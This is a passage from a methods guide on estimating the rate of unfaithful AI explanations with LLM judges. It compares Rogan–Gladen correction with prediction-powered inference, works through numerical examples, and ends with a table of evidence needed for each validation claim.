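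Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

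Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator, and the difference between the denominators with its interval. A small difference is reassuring but not enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in denominators included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

The correction also can't fix errors in the labels it relies on. If the team treated the people's verdicts as the truth, Judge B would have a detection rate of 20/30 and a specificity of 218/270. The correction would then change its flag rate from 24% to 10%, the share that the people flagged. The arithmetic would be correct, but the team would be reporting an estimate of how often readers object to explanations as the rate of unfaithfulness.

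### Combining a few trusted labels with many grades

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating detection and false positive rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the cheap predictions and subtract the average error found on a small labelled sample:

$$\hat\pi = \text{average of the judge's flags} - \text{average of (flag} - \text{true label) on the labelled sample}.$$

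A flag or an "unfaithful" label counts as 1, and no flag or a "sound" label counts as 0. Suppose the team picks 200 of the 3,000 new explanations at random, runs the hint experiment on them, and finds that 22 are unfaithful. Judge B flagged 18 of these and 18 of the other 178, so it flagged 18% of the sample, but only 11% was unfaithful. It flagged 17% of the remaining 2,800. Subtracting the 7-point difference found in the sample gives an estimate that 10% of the new explanations are unfaithful.

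The judge hasn't helped yet, however. The 200 labels alone give 11% with a margin of 4.3 points either way, and the combined estimate has a margin of 4.7. Subtracting the judge's average error adds more noise here than the extra 2,800 grades remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge only as much weight as it has earned:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}),$$

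where $\bar y$ is the average of the true labels, $\bar f$ the share flagged, and $\lambda$ a weight chosen from the data to make the variance as small as possible. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, which leaves the labels on their own. In this example $\lambda$ is 0.44, and the estimate is 0.11 + 0.44 × (0.17 − 0.18), or 10.6%, with a margin of 3.6 points.

The gain depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's grades and the true labels. With $n$ labels among $N$ explanations, the labels are worth

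$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}.$$

Here $\rho^2$ is 0.34, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 293 human labels alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and regards a judge below 0.2 as not worth using. On the original 300 explanations, Judge B reaches 0.43 and Judge A only 0.08. Although Judge A had a kappa of 0.78 with people, it would have barely improved the team's estimate of how many explanations are unfaithful. Arawjo also advises at least 30 labels for each condition compared, and treats 15 as the minimum.

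Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the prediction-powered estimate requires the labelled explanations to be a random sample of the material being assessed. If the team reused its original validation set, where the judge flagged 24% and the true rate was 20%, the basic prediction-powered estimate for the new material would be 17% − 4% = 13%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 10%, provided that the judge's detection and false positive rates hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour the tuned estimator because it is more precise when the labels are a random sample. With 40 to 50 human labels per comparison of two chatbots, their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen denominator, which is the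 detection rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.43 for one pair of chatbots and 0.14 for another with the same judge, so constant error rates are a strong assumption. A team that can get fresh labels should generally use the tuned method, with a separate random sample for each model.

A random sample may waste human ratings on explanations that the judge grades well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge grades every item and people then rate a subsample, with more ratings for the kinds of item where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The analysis has to weight each rating to correct for the unequal sampling.

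### Evidence for each claim

A paper could call both judges in the invented study "validated", but the word would mean something different for each. The two claims need different evidence and stop being valid for different reasons.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Events that call for a new validation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can substitute for a rater | A quality that people can assess from what they see; separate grades from at least three suitable raters; a replacement test for each criterion, with the margin fixed beforehand | A different audience; a new kind of explanation or subject |
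| The judge can rank models by faithfulness | External labels for explanations from every model; error rates for each model; corrected rates, with intervals for the differences | A new or updated model in the comparison |
| The judge can detect unfaithful explanations | External labels on held-out questions; detection and false positive rates with intervals, for each kind of defect; some naturally occurring failures | A new kind of hint or defect; models trained to score well with this judge |

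Under any of the three claims, the team needs to validate the judge again if the judge's version, the wording of the prompt, the scale or what the judge is shown changes. If only the base rate changes and the error rates hold, the team doesn't need a new validation, but it has to recalculate how far to trust a flag.
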